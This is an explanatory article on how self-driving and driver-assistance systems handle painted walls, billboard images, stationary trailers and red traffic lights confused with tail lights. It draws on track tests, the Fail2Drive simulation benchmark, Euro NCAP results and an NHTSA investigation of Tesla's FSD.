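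Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with FSD. He compared cars with two generations of Tesla's driving computer, HW3 and the newer HW4. Dnistran describes Paul's first attempt in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (2025). A truck held up the wall from behind, so driving into it would have wrecked the car.

The HW3 Model Y didn't react, and Paul had to brake hard on every run. He then crept towards the wall, which appeared on the car's display only when the car was almost touching it, according to Futurism. An HW4 Cybertruck showed the obstacle on its display early and stopped without help each time.

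A Cybertruck differs from a Model Y in more than its computer, so Paul ran a second comparison, this time between two Model Ys. Supercar Blondie's *Man does his own Looney Tunes-style wall experiment with Tesla's autopilot* reports the same difference between the older and newer hardware.

| Test | Car | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Tesla Model Y | Autopilot | Hit the wall |
| Rober | Lexus prototype | Luminar lidar | Stopped |
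| Paul, first test | Model Y, HW3 | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Driver had to brake on every run |
| Paul, first test | Cybertruck, HW4 | FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped on every run |
| Paul, second test | 2022 Model Y, HW3 | FSD 12.6.1 | Failed |
| Paul, second test | 2024 Model Y, HW4 | FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped on every run |

These results show that a car can detect such a wall with cameras alone. They also support the complaint that Rober's test did not represent Tesla's best system. But using FSD was not enough to pass the test, since both HW3 cars failed with it.

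The reason for the improvement is less clear, because the cameras, computer and software all changed together. Not Tesla App's *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video* notes that HW4 has much higher-resolution cameras and can process far more data. Finer images could help the software detect the edges of the wall or measure how the wall expands in the image as the car approaches. A larger network might be able to do this with the old cameras.

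Evening light may also have helped the Cybertruck detect the wall. Paul tested it in the evening, according to MotorBiscuit. A picture taken in bright daylight matches an evening landscape less well, and headlamps can light up the wall as one flat surface. A fairer test would alternate the cars on the same wall within a few minutes.

Tesla has since replaced the software that Paul tested. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* lists better handling of rare edge cases among the changes for HW4 cars in 2026. There appears to be no published wall test of version 14, so its response is unknown.

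### Fail2Drive's paired routes

Simulation lets researchers change one part of a scene and run the same drive again. In April 2026 Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz published *Fail2Drive*, a set of 200 routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The tests are closed-loop, meaning the system's steering and braking change what its sensors receive next.

The routes form 100 pairs. The two routes in each pair have the same location, road layout and traffic, but one contains something that was absent from the models' training. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road in the unchanged route and an animal crosses in the changed one. If a model passes the first and fails the second, the animal is the likely reason. The routes average 219 metres, short enough to link most failures to a single event.

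The 17 new types of scenario fall into four groups. One group requires the car to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and another requires it to slow down or stop for one. The behaviour tests require actions that are rare in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The robustness tests contain distractions the car should ignore, such as roadworks beside its lane.

The researchers tested seven models that had learned to drive from data. They also wrote a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's information, to check that the routes could be completed.

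| Model | Input | Success on unchanged routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
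| Rule-based driver | Simulator information | 97.0% | 95.3% |

On average, the learned models' success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value. The rule-based driver's success rate barely changed, so the new routes were still drivable.

For closer analysis, Gerstenecker and colleagues concentrated on the four learned models that did best on ordinary routes. They combined the success rate, *S*, with a driving score, *D*, which also gives credit for partly successful drives:

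*H* = 2·*D*·*S*/(*D* + *S*)

TransFuser++ had a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1 on the changed routes. Its combined score was 67.5, the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either number is low.

The combined score fell by an average of 53.6% on the behaviour tests, 33.6% when the car had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and only 7.2% when it just had to slow or stop for something unfamiliar. The models handled distractions best, although PlanT and SimLingo drove about 10% slower among them.

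When the researchers removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s score dropped from 33 to 0. PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the sign, even though PlanT received the exact position of every object. Both models seem to have learned to change lanes in response to a familiar arrangement of objects, without learning that the car must not drive into things.

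### Why the wall routes do not isolate the picture

In one of the behaviour scenarios, a large wall blocks the road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the wall. All four models, including TransFuser++, which uses lidar, fell from a combined score of about 100 to 0.

SimLingo was the clearest example of a model misled by a picture. It adjusted its planned path to follow the road shown on the wall and reported a vehicle in the picture as real. In another run, it tried to avoid a wall by changing lanes, but crashed.

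The score of 0 is weaker evidence about road pictures than it first appears, because the models also failed without one. One wall in five showed bricks instead of a road, and a combined score of 0 means that a model never succeeded.

PlanT's result supports this. It receives no images, so a printed road cannot mislead it, but it scored 0 too. Its failure must have another cause, probably what it learned to do about obstacles. In training, the models encountered only obstacles they could drive around, never a road where they had to wait.

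The pairing is also less informative here than in the other scenarios because the unchanged route had no wall. The changed route added an obstacle, the need to wait and, usually, a misleading picture. A better comparison would put a plain wall and a picture wall of the same size at the same spot. It would also score braking separately from waiting, since a car that stops at the wall but sets off too soon has perceived more than a car that hits it at full speed.

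On other routes, where trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, TransFuser++'s score fell by 27% and PlanT's by 69.5%. TransFuser++ could therefore stop at some complete blockages, but not at the walls. It may have relied on recognising the type of obstacle, and its training included vehicles but no walls.

Fail2Drive also tests for the opposite error, stopping when the car should keep going. In one scenario, an advertisement or bus stop carries a picture of a child or a red traffic light. The models did well on the robustness group that includes this scenario, but Fail2Drive doesn't report a separate result for it.

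All these models are research systems, and CARLA's images are only partly realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't expect their results to transfer directly to real roads, but they argue that a model has to handle such scenes in simulation before anyone can call it robust.

### Pictures on trucks, and ordinary trailers

Rober, Paul and Fail2Drive all used stationary walls. There is almost no direct evidence about pictures of roads on the backs of moving trucks. There may be no published track test of such a picture and no documented crash caused by one, but both are hard to confirm. A crash report might also leave out what was painted on the truck.

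However, Samsung's *The Safety Truck Could Revolutionize Road Safety* describes a prototype truck with a wireless camera on the front and four screens on the back. The screens showed following drivers the road ahead, even at night, to help them judge when to overtake. Samsung developed the truck with Argentina's two-lane roads in mind and tried it with a local business customer. The prototype no longer runs, and Samsung says it still needed tests and official approval.

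Samsung designed the screens for people and gives no results for driver assistance. A following car's software might treat the road on the screens as open, because live video lacks some of the motion clues that reveal a still picture. It might instead detect an oncoming vehicle on the screens and brake for it. A track test would be fairly simple, using a soft target with a screen attached to its back.

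Cars can also miss a truck that displays nothing unusual. In June 2026 Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, published track tests of automatic emergency braking. Every car had a camera and a radar, and all consistently detected the standard test target, a soft dummy car that manufacturers also use. When Euro NCAP replaced the dummy with the rear of real stationary trailers, detection fell in several cases.

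The tests included curtain-sided trailers, skeletal trailers (open frames for carrying containers), and the trucks that protect road workers from traffic. Newer systems did better than older ones, but Euro NCAP gives no detection rates to show how much better. It expects more than 15 years to pass before most cars on the road can avoid a stationary trailer.

The standard target may be part of the problem. A Euro NCAP official told Auto Express that some manufacturers had tuned their systems to do well in its tests at the expense of performance in real traffic. A detector tuned this way may recognise the dummy car reliably but do much worse on a skeletal trailer. Euro NCAP has reserved the right to add variations to its tests from 2026.

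Failing to detect a trailer is especially dangerous because the car can slide underneath it. Euro NCAP and its partners ran a car with a five-star rating into trailers at 56 km/h, with its driver assistance switched off. In one test, the guard at the back of the trailer gave little resistance, and the trailer bed cut through the passenger compartment. A guard built to a voluntary US standard let the car's structure protect the occupants, and such a guard works even when the car's perception has failed.

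### Braking for a picture of a van

A Li Auto L9 SUV made the opposite error on a Chinese motorway in 2024. It braked hard for a photograph of vans on a billboard, and the car behind ran into it. According to CarExpert, the billboard was above the road and nobody was hurt. Li Auto accepted that its system had mistaken the advertisement for a real vehicle and promised a software update.

Wu (2024) reports in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says* that the police nevertheless held the L9's owner fully responsible. A year earlier, another Li Auto model had braked for a picture of a runner on a billboard. Wu adds that cars from Xpeng, Nio, Aito and Tesla had been in similar accidents.

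CarExpert says the car's lidar detected the vans, but Li Auto's statement doesn't mention lidar. The camera is a more likely source of the error, because a lidar would have measured only the shape of the panel and could not have recognised the van pictured on it.

An oversized picture can make the error worse. If the software estimates distance from size, a van shown at twice its real height will seem half as far away as the billboard, and the car will brake sooner.

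The picture's height should show that the van isn't real. If the bottom of the van is 5.5 metres above the road, and the camera is at 1.3 metres with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the van's wheels would appear 42 pixels above the horizon at 100 metres. On a flat road, real wheels would appear below the horizon. But if the road climbs by 5%, a real van 100 metres ahead is up to 5 metres higher than the car. Software that rejected everything above the horizon would miss vehicles on hills, so it also needs to know the road's slope.

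Similar checks can work with images alone. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) covers experiments at Ben-Gurion University, where researchers misled driver-assistance systems with briefly displayed images. They also developed a countermeasure called Ghostbusters, which checks the depth, light and surroundings of each road sign the camera detects to determine whether the sign is real. The researchers did not test their images on cars that combine several kinds of sensor.

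### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with two eyes and no lasers, so cars should be able to drive with cameras. He has called lidar a "crutch" and believes it can detect that something is there but not what it is, whereas a camera system can do both. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, also favours using cameras alone.

Cameras are cheap, and using only one kind of sensor avoids having to reconcile conflicting measurements. Electrek reports that Tesla had trouble reconciling radar and camera data when its cars still had radar. Curved metal objects such as drinks cans could seem larger to the radar than they were, and stationary vehicles were hard to distinguish. Tesla also has an unusually large supply of training data, because millions of its cars carry cameras.

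Paul's tests support part of this argument, since the HW4 cars stopped at the wall without radar or lidar. According to the argument, a failure like the one in Rober's test should be fixed by improving the network, and an extra sensor would add cost and false alarms without solving the harder problem of understanding the scene.

The comparison with human drivers shows that images can contain enough information for driving, but not that a particular network can extract it. HW3 failed at a wall that HW4 detected, which suggests that a camera-based car's cameras, computer or software can limit what it detects.

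### The case for radar and lidar

Supporters of additional sensors argue that a car should measure distance directly wherever possible. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told Popular Science that lidar can determine how fast an object is moving, while a camera system has to estimate it. A single scene is also less likely to defeat several kinds of sensor than just one.

Lidar prices have fallen quickly, so cost is now a weaker objection to using it. Electrek judges that most professionals favour more sensors, though experts who spoke to Popular Science did not rule out systems based mainly on cameras.

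Waymo's safety record, sometimes taken as support for lidar, does not isolate lidar's effect, because Waymo's cars also differ from Teslas in their software and in where they operate. Fortune (2026) reports the company's claim of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. It also quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who thinks it is still unknown whether a robotaxi is more or less likely to crash than a human driver on the same trip.

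Both sides agree that self-driving cars need software that recognises what objects are, and that cameras are the best sensors for this. They disagree about whether camera software can become reliable enough in unfamiliar scenes without an independent measurement of distance. A few successful stops at a wall cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how often the software fails across many kinds of scene. The question matters more for robotaxis, which have no driver to brake as Paul did. Tesla wanted to expand its robotaxi service to seven new areas in 2026, according to Fortune.

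### How radar can detect a wall and software discard it

Adding a sensor does not guarantee that the car will use its measurements. Radar shows why. It measures how fast an object is getting closer from a change in the frequency of the returning radio waves, known as the Doppler shift:

Δ*F* = 2·*v*·*F*/*c*

Here *v* is the closing speed, *F* is the radar's frequency and *c* is the speed of light. With a typical 77-gigahertz car radar, a stationary object ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph produces a shift of about 9.2 kilohertz. The software subtracts the car's own speed to work out whether the object is moving.

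| Object ahead of a car at 40 mph | Closing speed | Object's own speed |
|---|---|---|
| Truck moving at 40 mph | 0 mph | 40 mph |
| Stationary truck | 40 mph | 0 mph |
| Bridge over the road | 40 mph | 0 mph |
| Metal drain cover | 40 mph | 0 mph |

The moving truck is easy to distinguish by its closing speed, but the stationary truck has the same closing speed as the bridge and the drain cover. Direction could separate them if the radar measured it precisely. A radar that can only separate objects at least 4 degrees apart cannot distinguish two objects side by side at 100 metres if they are less than 7 metres apart. If it also measures height poorly, a bridge may seem to be in the car's lane.

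A car that braked for every such signal would keep braking for bridges and signs. Engineers can prevent this by having the software ignore stationary objects unless the camera also detects a vehicle there. At a wall with a road printed on it, the radar might detect the obstacle, but the camera would show open road, so the software would discard the radar's measurement. The expert quoted by Wu describes car radars as less sensitive to static objects. Such filtering could also explain some of the missed trailers in Euro NCAP's tests, though Euro NCAP does not give a cause.

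Radar would probably be more useful behind a moving truck with a picture of a road on its back. It can distinguish the truck from the background by its speed, whatever the picture shows. If the truck then stops, the software can keep tracking it because it has already identified it as a moving object. The software has no such history for a truck that was already stationary when it first came into range.

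Radars that measure height and direction more finely reduce the need for this filter. Even these radars might have missed Rober's wall, because it was made of polystyrene foam, which lets most radio waves through. A concrete wall would be much easier to detect.

### Which sensor is allowed to trigger the brakes

Lidar measures position finely enough to tell a wall from a bridge. If its laser pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, they land about 17 centimetres apart on a wall 50 metres away. A wall 10 metres wide then returns nearly 60 points in each horizontal sweep. The car's response depends on how its software combines these points with the camera's results.

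Suppose the camera and the lidar each detect 99% of ordinary obstacles, and each raises a false alarm in 0.1% of empty moments. The camera never detects a wall with a road printed on it, while the lidar detects 99% of such walls. If their errors are otherwise independent, the choice of rule has a large effect:

| The car brakes if | Ordinary obstacles detected | Picture walls detected | False alarms in empty moments |
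|---|---|---|---|
| The camera detects an obstacle | 99% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Both sensors detect one | 98% | 0% | 0.0001% |
| Either sensor detects one | 99.99% | 99% | 0.2% |

Only the last rule protects against the wall, at the price of twice as many false alarms as the camera alone.

TransFuser++ has no such explicit rule. Its network learns in training how to combine camera and lidar data, and the researchers can only observe the result. On one Fail2Drive route, an unfamiliar obstacle was plainly visible in the lidar data, but the network did not detect it. On another, the network correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. A better lidar would not have fixed either failure. In the Uber crash in Tempe, too, the radar had detected the pedestrian well before impact.

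One remedy is a separate check that can brake the car without identifying the obstacle. It could brake when lidar points form a solid surface across the car's path for several frames. A wall returns so many points that the check could be strict and still detect it in time, while a plastic bag would return far fewer. Dense spray or the start of a steep hill could cause false alarms, so engineers would have to test the check on ordinary roads as well as on walls.

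The same measurements could help with billboards. If the camera system identifies a van but the lidar detects only a panel 5 metres above the road, the software could cancel the braking. That is riskier than letting lidar trigger the brakes, because a dark or wet vehicle may return few laser pulses. Before cancelling, the software would need evidence that the lane is clear, such as laser returns from the road surface beyond the supposed van.

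## Finding a red traffic light among red tail lights

Lidar and radar can't tell a red traffic light from a green one, so a car depends on its cameras for that. At night, the view of a busy junction may contain dozens of red lights, only one or two of which are traffic signals.

If the software mistakes a tail light for a red signal, the car brakes or waits for no reason. If it misses the real red signal among the other lights, the car may drive into crossing traffic.

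### From bright spots to a decision

The software first finds candidates, which are patches of the image that might be signals. *Traffic Light Detection* (Philipsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) describes how many early programs did this with an operation called the white top-hat. It makes a copy of the image without any bright patches below a certain size, then subtracts the copy from the original. This removes large bright areas such as the sky and leaves small ones such as a signal's lamp. One such detector found 90% of the signals in its test images, along with a very large number of false candidates.

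Next, the software classifies each candidate by colour and shape. Older programs set limits on hue and width-to-height ratio, and some looked for a dark box around the lamp. Modern neural networks usually find and classify signals in one pass.

The software then tracks the candidates over time. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Deep Traffic Light Detection for Self-driving Cars from a Large-scale Dataset*, give each candidate a running score:

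*s*(*t*) = min(*S*, *R·c*(*t*) + *γ·s*(*t* − 1))

Here *c* is the network's confidence in the current frame, *R* is a fixed reward, *γ* is a discount below 1 and *S* is the maximum score. Suppose *R* is 1, *γ* is 0.8 and *S* is too high to limit the score. A signal detected with a confidence of 0.9 in every frame builds up to a score of 4.5, while a reflection that appears in a single frame scores 0.9, and its score falls below 0.4 within four frames. The software adds up the scores for each colour and chooses the colour with the highest total.

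This filters out brief reflections well, but it could work badly on tail lights. In a line of traffic, the tail lights of the car ahead come in pairs and stay in almost the same place in the image. If the network detects both as red signals with a confidence of only 0.5, each builds up a score of 2.5. Their total is 5, more than the 4.5 of a single green signal. Kim and colleagues point out that real signals tend to appear in certain positions, but their formula has no term for position.

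Finally, the software has to decide which signal governs the car's lane. Some programs choose the largest and highest signal in the image, but Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* that this rule often fails at complex intersections. Their own program chooses the majority colour, or red if there is no clear majority. But their detector has no separate class for arrows, so if two green arrows for a turning lane hang beside one red signal for the lane going straight on, the program could wrongly choose green for a car going straight.

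Schmidt and colleagues also favour red over time. They weight the latest three frames 3, 2 and 1, newest first, and multiply each weight by 3 for red, 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 for no detection. One red frame after two green ones scores 9 to green's 6, so the result turns red at once, while a change from red to green takes two frames. This is a sensible precaution against missing a red signal, but a single tail light detected beside a single green signal creates a tie, which the program resolves as red.

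### What is left of a signal after dark

A typical American signal has lenses 30 centimetres across in a housing about a metre tall. At 60 metres, the housing is about 17 pixels tall in an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. By day, the software can identify the signal from its dark housing, its pole and the position of the lit lamp. At night the housing may be invisible, leaving only a red disc 5 pixels wide. A tail light 15 centimetres across looks as wide at 30 metres.

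Colour hardly helps, since both lights are red. A bright lamp can also overload a camera that has adjusted to the dark, so that the middle of the disc looks white. Many networks shrink the image to save time, which removes more detail. Kim and colleagues reduce each frame to 40% of its original width, so a 5-pixel disc becomes 2 pixels wide. They later re-examine at higher resolution only the candidates that the first network found.

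Engineers call examples like these hard negatives, meaning objects that don't belong to the class a detector is trained to find but resemble it enough to get high scores. Training on many of them usually helps. But if nearly all the tail lights in the training images appear in daylight with the car visible around them, the network may learn to reject them based on the car's body instead of the light itself.

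Software that looks for vehicles must also avoid mistaking red traffic lights for tail lights. *ProvRain* (2025) describes a night-time vehicle detector that finds anything resembling a light, then classifies it as "headlight", "taillight" or "artifact". Red traffic lights have no separate class, so the detector has to reject them as artifacts, along with street lamps and reflective signs.

While the car is moving, software can distinguish traffic lights from tail lights fairly well by how they move in the image. At 50 km/h, a signal 60 metres ahead moves up the image by about 18 pixels in the next second, while the tail lights of a car at a constant distance stay in place. In a stationary queue, neither light moves, so the software has to rely on other cues.

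### Height above the horizon

On a flat road, a light at height *H* and distance *Z* appears

*y* = *f*·(*H* − *h*)/*Z*

pixels above the horizon, where *h* is the camera's height and *f* is its focal length in pixels. With a camera 1.4 metres high and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a signal 5 metres up and 60 metres away is 60 pixels above the horizon. A tail light 0.8 metres up and 20 metres away is 30 pixels below it.

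A light higher than the camera appears above the horizon at every distance, and a lower one appears below it. One program that Philipsen and colleagues review therefore searched only above the horizon. On a flat road, this excludes the tail lights of most cars with almost no drawback.

Like the height check for pictures on billboards, this rule fails on hills. Suppose the road is level under the car but climbs at a 6% grade from the front bumper onwards. In the camera image, every light on the slope appears 60 pixels higher than it would on a level road, whatever its distance. A vehicle 60 metres ahead is 3.6 metres higher, and its tail lights appear 50 pixels above the horizon instead of 10 below.

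| Light | Height above the road beneath it | Distance | Position on a flat road | Position on a 6% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal | 5 m | 60 m | 60 pixels above | 120 above |
| Car's tail light | 0.8 m | 60 m | 10 below | 50 above |
| Car's tail light | 0.8 m | 20 m | 30 below | 30 above |
| High brake light on a bus | 3 m | 27 m | 59 above | 119 above |

Even on a flat road, the bus's upper brake lights are hard to tell from a signal, because they line up in the image with one more than twice as far away. When braking dips the car's nose by one degree, everything in the image moves up by about 17 pixels, enough to lift a tail light 60 metres away above the row where the software places the horizon.

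Philipsen and colleagues suggest using two cameras to measure each candidate's height above the road. The software would also have to measure the height of the road itself. On the 6% rise, the tail light at 60 metres is 4.4 metres higher than the road under the camera, nearly as high as an ordinary signal. The software would have to subtract the 3.6-metre rise to work out that the light is 0.8 metres above the road beneath it.

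### Searching where the map places the signal

A map of traffic signals narrows the search much further. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (2011), by the Google engineers Fairfield and Urmson, describes such a system. Philipsen and colleagues write that its map helps it perform solidly even at night and greatly reduces false positives.

The map stores the position of each signal and the lanes it controls. The car works out its position, calculates where each signal should appear in the camera image, and searches a small window around that point. A window of 60 by 60 pixels covers 0.4% of a 1280 × 720 image, so nearly all the tail lights fall outside it. The map also solves much of the problem of deciding which signal applies to the car's lane.

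The window has to be large enough to allow for errors in the car's estimated position and heading, which Schmidt and colleagues name as a weakness of map-based methods. A sideways error of half a metre moves a signal's expected position in the image by 8 pixels at 60 metres and by 25 pixels at 20 metres. A heading error of one degree moves it by about 17 pixels at any distance. At 100 metres, two signals 3 metres apart are 30 pixels apart in the image, so a one-degree heading error would place the window closer to the wrong one.

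A map without elevation can be worse than no map. On the 6% rise, it would place the signal 60 pixels above the horizon. A search window extending 30 pixels above and below that point would contain the tail light, at 50 pixels, but not the real signal, at 120. The software would then miss the signal and mistake the tail light for it. While the vehicle ahead is braking, the result might be correct by luck, because both lights are red. When its driver releases the brake, the lamp dims or goes out, and the software might register this as the end of the red signal.

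Storing each signal's height fixes most of this, provided that the car also estimates its own height and tilt correctly.

### New, moved and temporary signals

If a city installs a new signal, a car that searches only in mapped windows won't look for it until the map is updated. If workers move a signal to another pole, the window will be in the wrong place. The map's lane information can also go out of date. If a through lane becomes a turning lane, the car may detect every signal correctly but obey the wrong one.

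If the map shows a traffic light that the camera cannot find, the software can treat the light's colour as unknown and slow down. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about deliberate attacks that hide a light from a detector, but it applies equally to glare or a truck blocking the view.

Roadworks often use portable signals, which may not be on any map and can stand lower than permanent ones. A red lamp 2.5 metres up would appear just 18 pixels above the horizon from 60 metres away, so a detector that searches only where signals usually hang could miss it.

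Pavlitska and colleagues tested six detectors, all trained on the same images of ordinary traffic lights, on a portable signal of this kind before attempting any attack on it. They measured average precision, which is 1 for a detector that finds every signal with no false alarms. Every detector scored at least 0.97 on green. On red, the scores ranged from 0.997 down to 0.232, and in all three detector families the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The comparison rests on only 388 photographs of one signal, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, a detector that recognises an unfamiliar signal when it is green can often fail when it is red.

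A car can run a detector on the whole image and compare the results with the map. The research car used by Pavlitska and colleagues runs a separate detector on each of two camera streams, then combines the results with tracking and mapped positions. It accepts a detection only if it is within a certain distance of a mapped signal. This protects well against mistaking tail lights for traffic lights, but a strict version would also reject a portable signal that isn't on the map. A more cautious rule would let an unmapped red light slow the car if the light persists and is not attached to a vehicle.

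### Are false reds from brake lights harmless?

Fairfield and Urmson argued that mistaking brake lights for a red signal is fairly safe, because the car should already be braking for the vehicle ahead. If the argument is sound, engineers can set the detector to report red on weak evidence so that it misses fewer real red signals.

It holds best for a vehicle that is slowing in the car's own lane. An accurate map strengthens it. If a signal hangs directly over the lane, most brake lights that could enter its search window belong to vehicles straight ahead. At 60 metres, a window 60 pixels wide covers 3.6 metres of road, about one lane.

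Many signals, however, stand at the side of the road, where the window may cover another lane or a row of parked cars. A queue in a left-turn lane may have its brake lights on while the lane beside it is clear and has a green signal. If a car in the clear lane brakes needlessly, the driver behind may hit it. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 21 metres before braking. If both cars are travelling at that speed and brake equally hard to a stop, they collide if the gap between them was 14 metres, but a 28-metre gap lets the second car stop 7 metres short.

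The argument is also weaker at night, when tail lights stay on whether or not a vehicle is braking, and a few overexposed pixels may not show which lamp is lit. A self-driving car following another vehicle at a steady speed through a green signal might stop for that vehicle's tail lights. Even when the vehicle ahead is slowing, it may only be doing so for a bend, which doesn't justify a full stop.

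Philipsen and colleagues take nearly the opposite view from Google's engineers. They name a tail light mistaken for a red signal as a worst case for driver assistance, since it could cause needless emergency braking. The severity depends on how the car responds, because emergency braking for a doubtful red light is dangerous, but braking gently while the software checks a few more frames does little harm in most traffic.

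If the software has mistaken a tail light for the traffic signal, as in the hill example, the error looks harmless until the vehicle ahead drives away and the false red disappears. The car may then run the real red light. Fairfield and Urmson's argument covers unnecessary stops but not this risk.

### Tests by day and by night

Researchers have tested traffic-light detectors mostly in daylight. Philipsen and colleagues released the public LISA dataset of 46,418 video frames, recorded in varying light and weather, but ran their own comparison on two daytime drives, which lasted 11 minutes and passed 54 signals. They also discarded the bottom 40% of each image, which probably removed the tail lights of the nearest cars.

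Philipsen and colleagues compared a detector trained on examples with two that followed hand-written rules about colour or brightness. They scored each detector on a combination of precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real signals that the detector finds. The learned detector scored 0.40 and 0.32 out of 1 on the two drives, more than ten times the other detectors' scores. The brightness-based detector often ranked false candidates above real signals. The researchers attribute part of the learned detector's advantage to training on the whole signal, including its housing, instead of just the lamp. That advantage would probably shrink at night, when the housing is hard to see.

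An earlier study from 2013 did test detection at night and reported a rate of 93.5%. But as Philipsen and colleagues point out, it counted a signal as detected if the program found it just once in a video sequence. A car needs to know the signal's colour throughout its approach.

Neural networks then improved the daytime results. *Evaluating State-of-the-art Object Detector on Challenging Traffic Light Data* (Jensen, Nasrollahi and Moeslund, 2017) reports that the network YOLO scored 90.5% on one of the LISA drives, compared with 40.2% for the older learned detector. YOLO scored 58.3% when trained on the same images as the older detector, so much of the gain came from additional training data, including the other LISA test drive. The paper leaves night-time tests for later but cites a 2015 comparison in which a learned detector also beat rule-based ones at night.

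Kim and colleagues included night driving in their dataset of more than 60 hours, mostly from the San Francisco Bay Area, and named brake lights as a cause of false positives. They reported these results for round signals in single frames, after the second, high-resolution check:

| Signal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 68.0% | 29.5% |
| Green | 60.8% | 81.6% |
| Yellow | 6.0% | 30.9% |

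About a third of the red detections were wrong, and the detector missed about 70% of the red signals. The second check raised precision for green from 37.6% but slightly lowered it for red. Tracking gives the software more chances to find a signal. The researchers' test car drove a 6-kilometre route with 17 signalled intersections, by day and night. They describe the drives as successful but give no count of errors. They also don't report how many of the false reds were tail lights, or separate the night results from the day results.

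The newer tests are no more specific. In simulation, the best detectors of Schmidt and colleagues had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.999 out of 1. Adding traffic-light recognition to two driving models raised their overall driving scores from 40.4 to 46.1 and from 44.7 to 48.7 out of 100. The team fine-tuned and checked the detector with only 588 labelled images from the simulator, so the near-perfect F1 score is little evidence of how well it would work on real streets at night.

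*AnchorReasoning* uses real recordings of difficult drives and reports how often eight models confused red signals with green ones. After training on the new dataset, the rates ranged from 1.3% to 4.4%. This measure is more relevant to safety than an average over all colours, but it does not cover tail lights mistaken for signals.

None of these studies gives a separate error count for tail lights, and there may be no published benchmark that does. A detector's overall precision doesn't show how often it mistakes a tail light for a red signal, because a false red might also be a reflection, a shop sign or a pedestrian signal. Pavlitska and colleagues list average signal sizes from 11 × 23 to 35 × 56 pixels across datasets, so a high score on one dataset may come from easier images.

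A better test would label the source of every false red-light detection. It would report how many times per hour of night driving the detector mistakes tail lights for red signals, and what share of real red signals it misses on the same drives. It should include hills, buses and queues of turning vehicles. Tools such as TigAug, which alters traffic-light images to test detectors, could supply some of the rarer conditions.

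### The US investigation into Teslas passing red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, in a probe covering an estimated 2.9 million vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency had 18 complaints and one media report alleging that cars didn't stop fully at red lights, didn't stay stopped, or didn't detect and display the signal's colour correctly. It also had six reports of crashes in which a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light. Four of those crashes involved injuries.

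By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints and 14 reports from its mandatory crash-reporting scheme, but these totals also include cases of driving on the wrong side of the road or using the wrong lane. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It also asked how FSD had classified the signals, whether the classification was accurate, and whether it conflicted with map data. Finally, it asked how far FSD had driven, which is needed to turn the complaints into a rate.

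In January, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until April 17 to complete its accounts of the crashes. At the time, the company still had 8,313 records to review by hand. Since then, the investigation appears not to have led to a recall, been closed or been upgraded to an engineering analysis, the next stage. In March 2026, NHTSA did upgrade its separate investigation of FSD in glare, fog and dust.

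No public document from the red-light investigation mentions tail lights, and most of the evidence suggests other causes. Mistaking a tail light for a red signal would normally make a car stop. A car enters an intersection on red only if its software misses the signal, misreads its colour, follows a signal for another lane, or detects the red correctly but plans badly.

Some of the cars appear to have stopped completely before driving on. One owner told NHTSA that a Tesla waited at a red light for about 45 seconds, with no vehicle ahead of it in its lane before the intersection, and then suddenly accelerated through the light. A tail light directly in front is therefore unlikely to explain the error. The car may have responded to a green signal for another lane, but the complaint doesn't establish this.

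Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has acted to fix the problem there. As in Mountain View, the repetition suggests a lasting cause, which in Joppa was perhaps the layout of the signals or an error in the map. Tail lights seem less likely to be the cause because they change with the traffic, although a hill could repeatedly raise them into the wrong part of the image.

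Another owner told NHTSA that dashcam footage confirmed FSD's failure to recognise a red signal. Such footage can show that the signal was red and that the car moved, but not what the software detected. Tesla's internal records could show whether FSD lost track of the signal, confused it with another light, or detected it correctly but drove on.

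## Motorcycles, emergency vehicles and other unusual rear lights

Self-driving cars can mistake tail lights for traffic signals, but they also use them to detect vehicles. According to *Robust Detection, Association, and Localization of Vehicle Lights* (2023), tail and brake lights are the most visible feature of a vehicle ahead at night. Some programs therefore search the image for red patches, group them into horizontal pairs, and treat each pair as a vehicle. This method works better for ordinary cars than for motorcycles, fire engines with flashing beacons, or cars with a dead lamp.

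### Judging distance from two lamps

If two tail lights are *W* metres apart on the vehicle and *w* pixels apart in the image, the vehicle's distance is

*Z* = *f·W*/*w*

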